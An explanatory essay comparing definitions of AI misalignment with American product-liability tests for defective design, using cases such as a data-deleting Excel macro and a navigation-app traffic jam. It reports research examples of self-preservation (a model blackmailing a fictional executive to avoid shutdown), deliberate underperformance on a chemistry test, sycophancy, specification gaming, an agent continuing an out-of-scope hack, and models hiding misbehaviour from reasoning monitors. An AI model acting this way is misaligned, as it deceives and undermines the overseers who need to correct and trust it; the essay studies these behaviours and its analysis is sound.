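# Whose expectations define AI misalignment: developer intent, user expectation and the legal tests for defective design

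## What misalignment and product defect mean

An AI system is misaligned when it acts, or is disposed to act, against a chosen standard of what it should do. Researchers disagree about whose standard to use. Most often they use the developer's, so a system is misaligned when it acts against what the company that trained it intended. Product liability law, which is much older than this debate, makes sellers pay for injuries caused by their defective products. To decide whether a product's design is defective, American courts consider what ordinary users would expect of the product, or whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits. They mostly disregard what the maker intended.

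The terms "misalignment" and "product defect" are now applied to the same events. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to harm himself, its engineers may consider the model misaligned and his family's lawyers may consider the product defective, but neither conclusion determines the other.

### The four parties

Four parties have a stake in how an AI system behaves. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a service, the user uses that service, and the bystander is affected by it without using it. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT.

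The companies' own terms differ from those used here. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls deployers "operators". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of OpenAI, "developers" and users, where "developers" are deployers, the outside firms that build on OpenAI's models. Neither company's list includes bystanders, because both lists cover only those whose instructions a model should take, and bystanders give none. A company may well still write rules to protect them.

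The wishes of the four can differ even in a small case. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports one from ChatGPT's traffic. A user asked for an Excel macro, a short program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data under certain conditions. The request did not make clear whether to delete the entire row or only the cells in particular columns. ChatGPT assumed the entire row and supplied code with no confirmation step and no backup. The user ran it and lost all the data.

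The user presumably wanted a few cells emptied. OpenAI had the slightly different aim of a model that states its assumptions and asks when a request is unclear. It wrote this aim into its behaviour specification (a developer's published description of how its models should behave), and Sheahan classes the macro as a minor violation.

The original case could also include a deployer and third parties. The deployer might be a software firm that built the model into its spreadsheet program and told it to answer without asking follow-up questions, because customers dislike them. The third parties might be patients whose clinic appointments were in the rows. They never used the chatbot, and they would surely have preferred a backup. In this version, the model obeyed the deployer, misread the user, broke the developer's rule in a small way and left the patients worse off. Whether it was misaligned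 depends on which party's point of view is used to judge it.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses a similar model with slightly different parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. In this model, a system can go wrong by favouring one party to the detriment of another, for example by manipulating a user to serve the developer's goals. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, discusses this last case and cites Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who proposed the four-party model, as observing that the usual framings of alignment have tended to leave it out. The developer-intent standard, for instance, would miss it if a developer wanted its chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, because a chatbot that did so would meet the standard even if it harmed the user.

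A standard based on intentions serves bystanders no better. A speaker at the University of Oxford argued that it gives an AI system too little guidance when several parties are involved and doesn't account for the need to justify the system's operation to the people it affects.

### Liability without fault

In the nineteenth century, people hurt by a product could generally sue only the party they had a contract with. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how new technologies weakened this rule. The arrival of cars led courts to let injured people sue a manufacturer they had no contract with, if they could prove it had been careless. Mass production then made carelessness very hard to prove, because the evidence was inside the factory.

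In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), the Supreme Court of California removed the need to prove negligence. William Greenman was using a home power tool when a piece of wood flew out of it and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed screws too weak to hold the machine together against normal vibration. The manufacturer argued that he had given notice of his complaint too late under the rules for sales warranties. The court held that those rules did not apply, and that a manufacturer is liable if a defect injures someone when it has put the article on the market knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects. The court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries because the injured are "powerless to protect themselves". It also cited earlier decisions in which courts refused to let a manufacturer define the scope of its own responsibility.

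This is strict liability, under which the seller is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care", as CALI's teaching text *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* sets out. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose "restatements" summarise the law for courts to adopt or not, wrote the rule into section 402A of its second restatement of torts. The vast majority of states have adopted the section, according to the CALI text.

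California soon extended the same protection to bystanders. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), a nearly new station wagon had apparently dropped its drive shaft, swerved across the road and hit an oncoming car. The Supreme Court of California allowed the people in both cars to sue. It added that bystanders ought, if anything, to get more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect the goods and choose a reputable maker, and bystanders usually can't do either. By that reasoning, people who have no voice in an AI company's chain of command have the strongest claim on the manufacturer.

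Strict liability still requires a defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose part on products dates from 1998, distinguishes three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure of the individual product from its intended design. Sharkey's example is a soft-drink bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass.
- A design defect is a fault in the design itself, shared by every unit made as planned.
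- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. In the macro's case, a line telling the user that the code removes whole rows would have been such a warning.

The maker's intention matters for a manufacturing defect. In a 2007 Texas case reprinted by CALI, a jury awarded damages to Tiburcio Ledesma, whose Ford pickup's rear axle assembly had come apart. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output. The court reasoned that, without that question, jurors might have held Ford liable for the design, which in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative. The manufacturing defect test is thus the closest match in product liability to the developer-intent standard, since both judge the product against the maker's plan. In a design case, courts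 judge the plan itself, either by consumer expectations or by weighing risks against benefits. A product may pass one test and fail the other, according to H2O's open casebook *Products Liability*.

The injured person must also show that the defect caused the injury. Many injuries involve products that work as they should. H2O gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car with no apparent defect. The kind of loss also matters. California's courts have described strict liability as a doctrine for physical injuries, in a 1965 passage quoted in *Shepard v. Superior Court*. The restatements add property damage, but it is doubtful whether lost spreadsheet rows qualify, so the user of the macro might well have no claim at all.

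The developer and deployer of an AI system are often different firms. Courts have held component suppliers liable alongside the makers of finished goods, and Sharkey infers that a model's developer may be liable for harm done by a service that someone else built on it. Product liability also requires a product, and Geistfeld (2025), in *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, describes courts as only starting to confront whether software is a product or a service. Sharkey would count mass-market chatbots as products because the same code reaches everyone, but grants that a model tuned to a single law firm's past work looks more like a service.

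### Diagnosing a system and assigning a cost

A finding of misalignment identifies a problem in how a model tends to behave, whether or not anyone has been harmed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that many of the most worrying examples come from staged experiments. In one, a model placed in a simulated company read fictional emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Nobody was harmed, since the executive was fictional, but the result was still useful because a developer that knows of such a tendency can retrain the model, keep certain tools away from it or hold back its release.

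A court rules on whether a product is defective to decide who pays for an injury, the injured person or the defendant. It can do this without knowing why the model behaved as it did or whether it would do so again.

A standard may therefore work well for diagnosis and badly for assigning costs, or the reverse. Developer intent is convenient for diagnosis because the developer knows roughly what it wanted, has often written it down, and can test a model against it before release. But as a rule for assigning costs, it would favor the defendant, who could escape liability by having intended very little, or by having intended the feature that caused the damage.

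Unlike developer intent, the expectations of ordinary users give an injured person a measure that the maker does not control. But they are little help with another model that CSIS describes. During a chemistry test, that model came across a note that it would not be deployed if it scored too well, and it reasoned that it should get some of the answers wrong. Ordinary users have no expectations about chemistry evaluations, though the developer would very much want to know about this reasoning.

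The division is not strict, because liability also affects what companies do before anyone is injured. Sharkey defends it largely as a deterrent, because a company that expects to pay for injuries will test more and add precautions before it sells a product. Lawsuits also reveal risk information that regulators lack. A developer that expects juries to judge its chatbot by users' expectations has a reason to train it to meet them, and the courts' standard then becomes part of what the developer intends. But this pressure depends on injuries that lead to lawsuits, and a model that hides its abilities in a test may never cause such an injury.

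### Whose standard, what knowledge, what harm

Arguments about whether a system "was misaligned" often run three questions together: whose standard counts, whether the system must know that it is breaking that standard, and whether harm must follow. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) answer all three by defining a misaligned system as one that knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. CSIS uses a looser definition that covers any divergence from what developers or users intended, even advice to walk to a car wash. Lange focuses on what the developer owes the user. He compares the developer to a fiduciary, someone who, like a trustee, must act in another's interest, and he holds that a developer can breach such a duty without harming anyone.

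| Account | Whose standard counts | Must the system know? | Must harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | The developer's | Yes, in a broad sense of knowing | Yes |
| CSIS | The developer's or the user's | No | No |
| Lange | What the developer owes the user | No, since the duty is the developer's | No |
| Strict liability for a design | Ordinary users' expectations, or a balance of risks and benefits | No | Yes |

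The definitions in the table classify the deleted spreadsheet differently, even though the facts about the macro are the same in each case. Under the CSIS definition it is misalignment, because the user intended something else. Shah and colleagues would more likely call it a mistake, their term for harm that the system did not know it would cause, such as an AI agent burning out a power line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. But they might still call it misalignment, because they stretch "knowing" to cover an "instinctive" bias that a model has picked up in training, and a trained habit of guessing instead of asking might qualify. For Lange, the chatbot's slip would matter less than how the developer had set it up and whether the developer had put users' interests first in doing so. A court might never consider whether the chatbot was defective, because there may be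 no injury that the law recognises.

Three standards apply to each of the failures below. The first, developer intent, is whether the system acted against what its developer meant it to do. The second, user expectation, is whether it was less safe than ordinary users would expect, which is not the same as what one particular user had in mind. The third, risk-utility balancing, is whether the dangers of the design outweighed its benefits, usually judged by comparison with a safer design the maker could have chosen.

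Leaving aside whether anyone could sue, the macro does poorly on all three tests. It broke OpenAI's specification, though only slightly. Most people would not expect an unclear request to make them lose everything, although a sceptical juror might say that anyone who runs unfamiliar code should keep a copy. A confirmation step would have required one click from the user.

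## Definitions that judge an AI system by what people intended

Researchers have worded the developer-intent standard in several ways, which cover different failures. Google DeepMind's version, from Shah and colleagues, is among the narrowest. It counts a system as misaligned only if the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper qualifies all three conditions (knowledge, harm and the developer's intent), partly in footnotes and partly in a longer definition later on.

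### Knowledge, harm and the developer

"Knowingly" covers much more here than in conversation. Besides the instinctive biases mentioned earlier, Shah and colleagues include a model that does harm openly and a model whose training has taught it to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good.

The longer definition replaces knowledge with intrinsic reasons. A model's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one that the system could in principle predict, which means it lies in the model or its training. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, a chatbot might joke about death to a user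 who, unknown to the chatbot, is at a funeral. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake because the joke would normally have been funny and nothing inside the model could have revealed the problem.

They do count sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests) as misalignment. In an experiment they cite, users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's evaluation agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. The likely reasons are intrinsic and don't require the model to be plotting anything: human raters gave better marks during training to answers that matched their own views, and some part of the model detects the user's feelings, which then affect its evaluation.

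This breadth makes it hard to separate misalignment from mistakes. One of the paper's examples of a mistake is an AI system that took sarcasm for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. But a model that has read a great deal of sarcasm may well contain an internal signal that the remark was a joke. If a probe could find that signal, the suggestion would arguably count as misalignment, and nobody can tell which it was from the answer alone.

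The harm condition is stricter than it looks, because the paper is about harm severe enough to hurt humanity significantly, though some of its examples, such as biased loan decisions, are far less severe. Taken literally, the condition would also exclude the model that threatened a fictional executive in a staged experiment, since nobody was hurt. Shah and colleagues can't quite mean this, because they plan to prevent harm "even if the model is misaligned", which only makes sense if a model can be misaligned before it does any damage. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) avoids this problem by defining misalignment as a discrepancy between a system's objectives and those its developers intended. This definition requires neither harm nor knowledge, but applying it requires finding out what the system's objectives are.

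The two versions also differ in the developer's role, since the short one refers to what the developer intended and the long one to what the designers would endorse. Endorsement covers more behaviour, because a developer can object to something it never thought about beforehand. It also lets the developer decide afterwards whether its own product failed.

### Misuse, mistakes and structural risks

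Shah and colleagues place misalignment among four areas of risk, which they separate by what drives the harm.

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Giving confident answers that it knows are wrong and that human checkers accept |
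| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The world is complex | Making a poor medical decision because doctors passed on a key fact only by word of mouth |
| Structural risks | Harm builds up among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | AI companions that distract people from their relationships |

The authors acknowledge that these areas overlap. A misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They aim to group problems that call for similar remedies. Ordinary testing deals with mistakes fairly well, but a system that works against its developer may behave well during the test. The developer therefore has to treat it like an insider who might be disloyal, limiting its access and monitoring it closely.

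None of the four risk areas that Shah and colleagues list fits a developer that intends the harm. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes all involve consequences that the developer did not intend, and structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends. A company that built its chatbot to keep lonely people talking, and accepted the resulting harm, would at most appear under structural risks. The paper leaves those out of scope because they are much harder for a developer to address, but this company could address the harm by deciding to build its chatbot differently. Shah and colleagues never claimed that their list was exhaustive. The gap may not matter much for planning research, but it matters a good deal to anyone who uses the list to assign blame.

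### Trying to help and getting it wrong

Under an older definition, from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition mentions neither harm nor developers. The operator here is whoever the system works for, whereas Anthropic uses the word only for deployers. Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about the operator's tastes and still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability.

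Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano calls this assistant aligned, drawing on a philosophical distinction between two readings of "trying to do what she wants". The *de dicto* reading is that the assistant is trying to do whatever she wants, which is true of the apple buyer. The *de re* reading refers to the particular thing she wants, and the assistant isn't trying to buy oranges. Christiano requires only the *de dicto* reading. He grants that requiring the *de re* reading would be defensible, but it would bring in many problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need different techniques.

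By this definition, the model that wrote the spreadsheet macro may have been aligned. Christiano expects an aligned system to consider asking a clarifying question, weighing how much the decision matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. Deleting data is a strong reason to ask. But he accepts that an aligned system can misjudge whether to ask, so the lost rows are weak evidence of what the model was trying to do.

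Neither Christiano nor Shah and colleagues count honest mistakes as misalignment, but they would disagree about some systems with sincere but false beliefs. In one of the DeepMind scenarios, training rewarded an AI trader for making money and penalised it when it got caught trading on inside information. The trader might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate. If it sincerely thinks its operator wants these trades, Christiano's definition seems to make it aligned but badly mistaken. Shah and colleagues call it misaligned because the fault came from the training.

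Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for an AI system to have a motive, and it would be wrong to infer the motive from what training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. He considers "what H wants", where H is the operator, an even bigger problem than "trying".

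*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) gives a later definition, intended to be more practical, for agents that operate a computer. An action is aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not, say, a command that someone has planted on a web page, can reasonably be seen as a step towards the user's task, and has no unauthorised or undesired consequences. A clumsy or failed attempt still counts as aligned if it was genuine. However, the condition about consequences would exclude some of the errors that Christiano's definition allows, so buying the apples might count as aligned but deleting the rows would not.

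### Judging by results

Christiano's idea is now usually called intent alignment. Outcome alignment, by contrast, defines a system as aligned if its effects match what people want, or what is good. This is closer to what people ultimately care about, and it doesn't require a theory of what a machine is trying to do. Its weakness is that any improvement in skill then makes a system more aligned. A well-meaning but incompetent assistant and a competent saboteur both produce bad results, but a developer would want to treat them very differently.

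Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have done well. If transformers later caused severe harm to society, a definition based on results would make the system misaligned in retrospect. Such a definition also wouldn't specify how long to wait before deciding.

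Großmann compares this to hindsight in negligence law, where a court judges an action by what people could have known at the time. He also wants researchers to specify the intention in advance, because intentions are invisible and easy to reconstruct afterwards. Once something has gone wrong, almost any harm can look "unintended". The legal comparison is limited, because negligence is about whether someone was careless, and strict liability exists largely to spare injured people from having to prove carelessness. But his point about evidence applies to any definition that depends on intent, including DeepMind's.

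### Letting the party vary

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". This definition requires neither harm nor knowledge. The report's example is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody had intended this, so the chatbot counts as misaligned whichever group's intentions are used.

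The wider list covers cases that DeepMind's definition leaves out. It includes society, so it covers the clinic patients whose appointments disappeared with the spreadsheet rows, even if they never used the chatbot. It also covers people harmed by a product that works just as its developer planned. The drawback is that almost every widely used system conflicts with the intentions of some community, and the paper provides no rule for choosing the right context. Its box on the causes of misalignment returns to goals that conflict with the developers' intentions.

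*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* offers a partial rule: favouring one party counts as misalignment only if it is *disproportionate*, whether the system favours the user over society or society over the user. A chatbot that refused every question about household chemicals because one person in a million might misuse the answer could be disproportionately favouring society. Someone still has to decide what proportion is fair, and that is a moral judgement that can't be derived from a record of anyone's intentions.

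Research on coding agents often judges the agent from the point of view of the user, in this case a programmer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, distinguishes failing to do what the programmer explicitly asked from failing to work out what the programmer meant. It counts either failure only if the programmer objects or corrects the agent in the conversation, so it misses cases where the programmer discards the code without comment. It also excludes actions the agent took on its own initiative, because there was no instruction to compare them with, though a researcher worried about AI systems escaping control would want to look at those first.

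### Writing the intention down

A behaviour specification meets Großmann's demand for an intention fixed in advance. It has a date, and outsiders can read it and compare it with what the model does.

OpenAI revised its specification, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. The others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls faithfulness the foundation and describes it as understanding people and helping them pursue what matters to them. OpenAI sets the boundaries, deployers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI therefore largely intends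 the model to serve other people's intentions. A model that misunderstands its user has usually also failed to do what its developer wanted, so the developer-intent standard is much closer to the user's point of view than its name suggests.

The revised Model Spec also addresses the problem of the apples and oranges. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the previous version and quotes a passage that warns against two opposite errors: following instructions only literally, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with the model's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

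OpenAI wants the model to read instructions from deployers and from OpenAI, including the Spec itself, in the same way. This is sensible, but it makes the Spec harder to use as a checklist. A tester can easily see whether a model asked before deleting a file, but it is much more a matter of opinion whether the model understood the spirit of a long document.

OpenAI has built a set of evaluations that score its models against the Spec, and reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures predate the October revision, but *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its current models also "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The scores are useful, and a developer with only a vague idea of its intentions could not have produced them, but OpenAI wrote the rules,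 designed the test and graded the answers itself.

A developer can change its written rules. Mowshowitz points out that the duty to control side effects used to be a root-level rule, which users cannot override, and is now a user-level rule, which they can. The practical difference may be small, but if the written rules define misalignment, editing them can reclassify a failure as acceptable behaviour without any change in the model.

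Another edit affects the definition more directly. The old list of risks separated misaligned goals from execution errors, while the new one groups both as failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep them apart. Christiano's definition depends on that distinction, but it hardly matters to someone checking behaviour against written rules, because breaking a rule counts as a failure whatever the model was trying to do.

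### Finding a company's intent

A company's published rules are only one sign of what it wants. The answers it rewards in training and its commercial interests are others, and the three may conflict. Sycophancy is the obvious example. According to Constantin, the revised Spec tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear. But suppose raters prefer flattering answers, so training rewards them, and flattered users come back more often and pay for longer. A model that flatters would then break the written rule while doing what its training rewarded and serving the company's commercial aim.

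Shah and colleagues judge an AI system by its designers' wishes rather than its training rewards. They call it "specification gaming" when the rewards or training data create incentives that the designers would not want, so a model can be misaligned because it does what its training encouraged. This standard seems right, because rewards are often ambiguous even when nobody has made an obvious error. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to that spot had earned the same reward as collecting the coin during training, so the researchers' intention couldn't be inferred from the reward alone. We know they meant the coin only because the purpose of such a game is obvious.

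A company's purpose is rarely so obvious. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that developers mostly aim to serve users but typically have other goals too. "The developer" also includes many people who may want different things from the same chatbot, such as the staff who write the specification, the engineers who choose the rewards and the managers who set growth targets. Shah and colleagues presumably mean the engineers when they refer to what "system designers" would endorse, but a manager can overrule an engineer.

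Großmann lists several things people mean by an intention: an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that someone would have endorsed. The judgment of the flattering chatbot changes with almost every one. The chatbot violates the explicit instruction but advances the broader goal, if that goal is growth. If the company's tests had shown that the new training would make the model flatter people, and the company released the model anyway, flattery was an expected consequence and is hard to call unintended. After a public scandal, nobody at the company would endorse the flattery.

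For most purposes, a company's written rules are the best available evidence of what it intended, because they are public and come before the event. They are weaker evidence if the company never seriously trained its models to follow them. It would help to know whether the company tests its models against the rules and whether it has ever delayed a release because a model failed. Courts looking for a manufacturing defect similarly compare the product with its maker's own specifications. However, a specification may not be fully consistent. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), opens with an overview of goals and trade-offs, meant mainly for human readers, and continues with direct instructions to the model, so a model could follow every instruction and still undermine one of the goals.

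### The traffic jam in the snow

A hypothetical incident shows how far the definitions diverge, even on software that nobody would suspect of scheming. In it, a company releases four changes to its navigation app. The app now gives slightly more weight to routes with fewer turns, uses social media to detect collisions, steers drivers away from expected congestion more aggressively and shows them fewer alternative routes. The changes looked good in simulations, and most users liked each one on its own.

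One January day, seven collisions happen within half an hour on an icy road leading away from a ski resort. The best detour is a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour. To avoid overfilling a detour, the app limits how many vehicles it sends there, but it applies the limit to each collision separately, so it can send up to 2,800 vehicles an hour onto the same road. The county road has no mobile reception, so the app cannot detect the jam and keeps sending cars. In two hours it diverts 5,000 vehicles. The jam reaches 14 miles, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

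The app failed badly if judged by its results. It is also misaligned under Bengio and colleagues' definition, whichever party's intentions are used, because the company, the drivers and the people living along the county road all did not want this outcome. Christiano's definition barely applies, since he notes that alignment becomes hard to talk about in systems with very low capabilities, and a routing program isn't trying to please anyone. If it were, it would be comparable to the assistant who bought 5,000 apples.

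Under DeepMind's short definition, the jam is a mistake, because the app did not know that it was causing harm. Although thousands of drivers were involved, it isn't a structural risk, because one better safety check in one system would have prevented it. The longer definition is less clear. The missing reception is an extrinsic reason, like the funeral, but the faulty safeguard was in the software from the start. The app had recorded every diversion and the road's capacity, and could have predicted the overload by adding up seven numbers. That looks a lot like an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. The wording doesn't settle whether the jam is a mistake, but Shah and colleagues were thinking of trained models and would probably still call it one.

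A written specification might not have settled the question either. The app would have broken a company rule that said "never send more cars down a road than it can carry", but followed one that said "no collision may divert more than 400 vehicles an hour onto this road". Both rules reasonably describe what the engineers meant when they wrote the safeguard.

### How narrow the definition should be

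The best reason not to count the traffic jam as misalignment is that it needs a different remedy. A simulation with several collisions on one road would have exposed the fault, because the app would have behaved in the test as it did in the snow. A developer can't rely on a system that acts as an adversary to behave the same way in tests as in use. If "misalignment" covers both, a company could fix many navigation bugs and report great progress on alignment without learning anything about whether its models deceive it.

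A broad definition also makes some arguments sound stronger than they are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the common argument that misaligned AI agents may disempower humanity because humanity will soon deploy many of them. If misalignment means having somewhat undesirable goals, the premise is unsurprising, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument needs a much stronger premise, for example that the agents will give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people.

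The case against a narrow definition is that it favors the developer. A company can escape any standard based on its own intent by intending very little, or by intending the harmful feature. Under DeepMind's wording, it can also answer almost any complaint by saying that the model did not know what it was doing. Outsiders would find this difficult to disprove, since they usually cannot inspect the model's internal activity, and even those who can may not know what to look for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that scientists still largely do not understand what goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. Much research therefore uses a simpler definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which does not depend on what the model knows.

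Knowledge is easiest to prove when a model writes down its reasons. Großmann quotes an AI agent that, while taking part in the 2026 hack of the platform Hugging Face, wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and carried on. But he also cites research showing that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can encourage it to hide its misbehaviour. Knowledge is therefore hardest to prove in the kind of deceptive model for which Shah and colleagues designed their definition.

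## The two tests American courts use for a defective design

A person who sues over a product's design has to show that the design is defective, but does not have to prove what the maker intended. American courts have developed two tests for deciding whether a design is defective, both derived from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1965 rule on strict liability.

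### The ordinary consumer

Section 402A applies to products sold "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". Under the Institute's comments on the section (reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*), a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than the ordinary consumer who buys it would expect, given what people in the community commonly know.

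Good whiskey therefore passes, although it makes people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, but whiskey with a dangerous amount of fusel oil fails. Good butter passes even if it leads to heart attacks, but butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil fails.

In both pairs the bad product is a spoiled version of the good one, so buyers have something to compare it with. Buyers can't make that comparison with a design defect, because every unit has it. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, points out that section 402A gave courts little help with these cases, and some legal scholars think the section was only about malfunctions. Courts had to work out for themselves how to judge a product made exactly as planned.

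### Barker and the loader on the slope

In August 1970 Ray Barker was filling in as the operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a very large forklift, on a construction site at the University of California at Santa Cruz. The regular operator had called in sick, and later testified that he had been afraid to make that day's lifts on such steep ground. Barker had driven the loader only a few times. As he raised a load of lumber towards the second storey of a building, he felt a vibration. His co-workers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away.

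Barker's experts criticized the loader for having no seat belts, roll bar, "park" position or outriggers, which are arms that extend to the ground to steady a machine. They also said an operator could easily knock the lever that kept the load level. The manufacturer, Lull Engineering, replied that the loader was stable on the ground it was meant for, that this job needed a crane, and that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape. The trial judge told the jurors that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the defendants by 10 votes to 2.

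In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), California's highest court reversed that judgment and found two faults in the instruction. "Intended use" could have led jurors to reject the claim because Lull never meant an inexperienced worker to operate the loader, even if it could easily have foreseen that one would. "Unreasonably dangerous" treated consumers' expectations as a "ceiling" on the maker's responsibility, when the court thought they should be a "floor". A product less safe than people expect is defective, but one that meets their expectations may be defective too, because people often have no idea how safe it could have been.

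The court therefore held that a design is defective in either of two cases:

- The product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- The design caused the injury, and the maker fails to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers.

For the second test, Tobriner wrote that jurors may consider, among other factors, how serious the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design is feasible, what that design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for the product and the consumer.

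The second test in *Barker* is unusual in where it places the burden of proof. Normally the person who sues has to prove every part of her case. Under this test, she only has to show that the design caused her injury. The manufacturer then has to justify the design, and it loses if the jurors find the evidence evenly balanced. The court reasoned that the cost and feasibility of alternatives are technical matters that the manufacturer understands and the injured person usually doesn't.

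Tobriner also explained why jurors need a definition of "defective design". Without one, they might conclude that a product that matches its intended design can never be defective, which the court regarded as an extreme to avoid. The developer-intent standard leads to much the same conclusion about an AI system that does just what its developer wanted.

### Soule and the limits of everyday experience

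*Barker* left open how jurors should choose between the two tests. In January 1984 another car skidded into Terri Soule's Chevrolet Camaro. The collision tore loose a bracket that held her left front wheel. The wheel collapsed backwards and crushed the floor under the pedals, and both her ankles broke. She blamed a poor weld, which would be a manufacturing defect, and the design of the bracket and frame, which did not stop the wheel if the bracket failed. Her experts compared the Camaro with the Ford Mustang, whose frame would stop the wheel. General Motors (GM) answered that the Mustang's design was not clearly safer in every kind of collision and that the crash would have broken her ankles anyway.

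The trial judge instructed the jury on both of *Barker*'s tests, and the jury awarded Soule $1.65 million. GM appealed, arguing in part that ordinary consumers have no expectations about wheel brackets. Baxter (1994), in *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, agreed with GM on this point. The consumer-expectations test applies only when users' everyday experience is enough to conclude that a design was not even minimally safe. Baxter's examples are a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight, one whose brakes fail as it leaves the dealership, and one that rolls over and catches fire in a two-mile-an-hour collision. But no ordinary driver knows how a Camaro's frame should behave after an oblique blow near the left front wheel at a disputed speed. In a case like that, jurors have to weigh the design's risks and benefits.

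The choice of test also determines what evidence the jurors hear. In an earlier case that Baxter discusses, a bus passenger fell during a sharp turn because there was no bar within reach of her seat. She needed only her own account and photographs of the bus, since jurors know what it is like to ride one. When everyday experience is enough, neither side may call an expert on what consumers expect, and the maker may not use experts to argue that the benefits of its design outweighed the danger. Experts may still explain how the accident happened, and they may describe what users of a specialised product expect if most jurors have never used one.

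GM won the legal argument but still had to pay, because the court thought it very unlikely that the jurors had based their decision on ordinary drivers' expectations. The lawyers had treated the design as a technical question throughout the trial, and nobody had told the jurors that the Camaro fell short of those expectations.

California's courts have since applied the consumer test to airbags, the warning lights on a forklift and a driver's seat that collapsed backwards. They have refused to apply it to rare side effects of drugs and to tyre treads that separate. The California Court of Appeal also refused to apply it in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Four days after buying a Tesla Model X, Mallory Harcourt left its doors open and the key fob inside. The car had no start button. Her son, aged two and a half, climbed in, pressed the brake, moved the gear selector and pressed the accelerator.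 The car pinned her against a wall, breaking her leg and pelvis.

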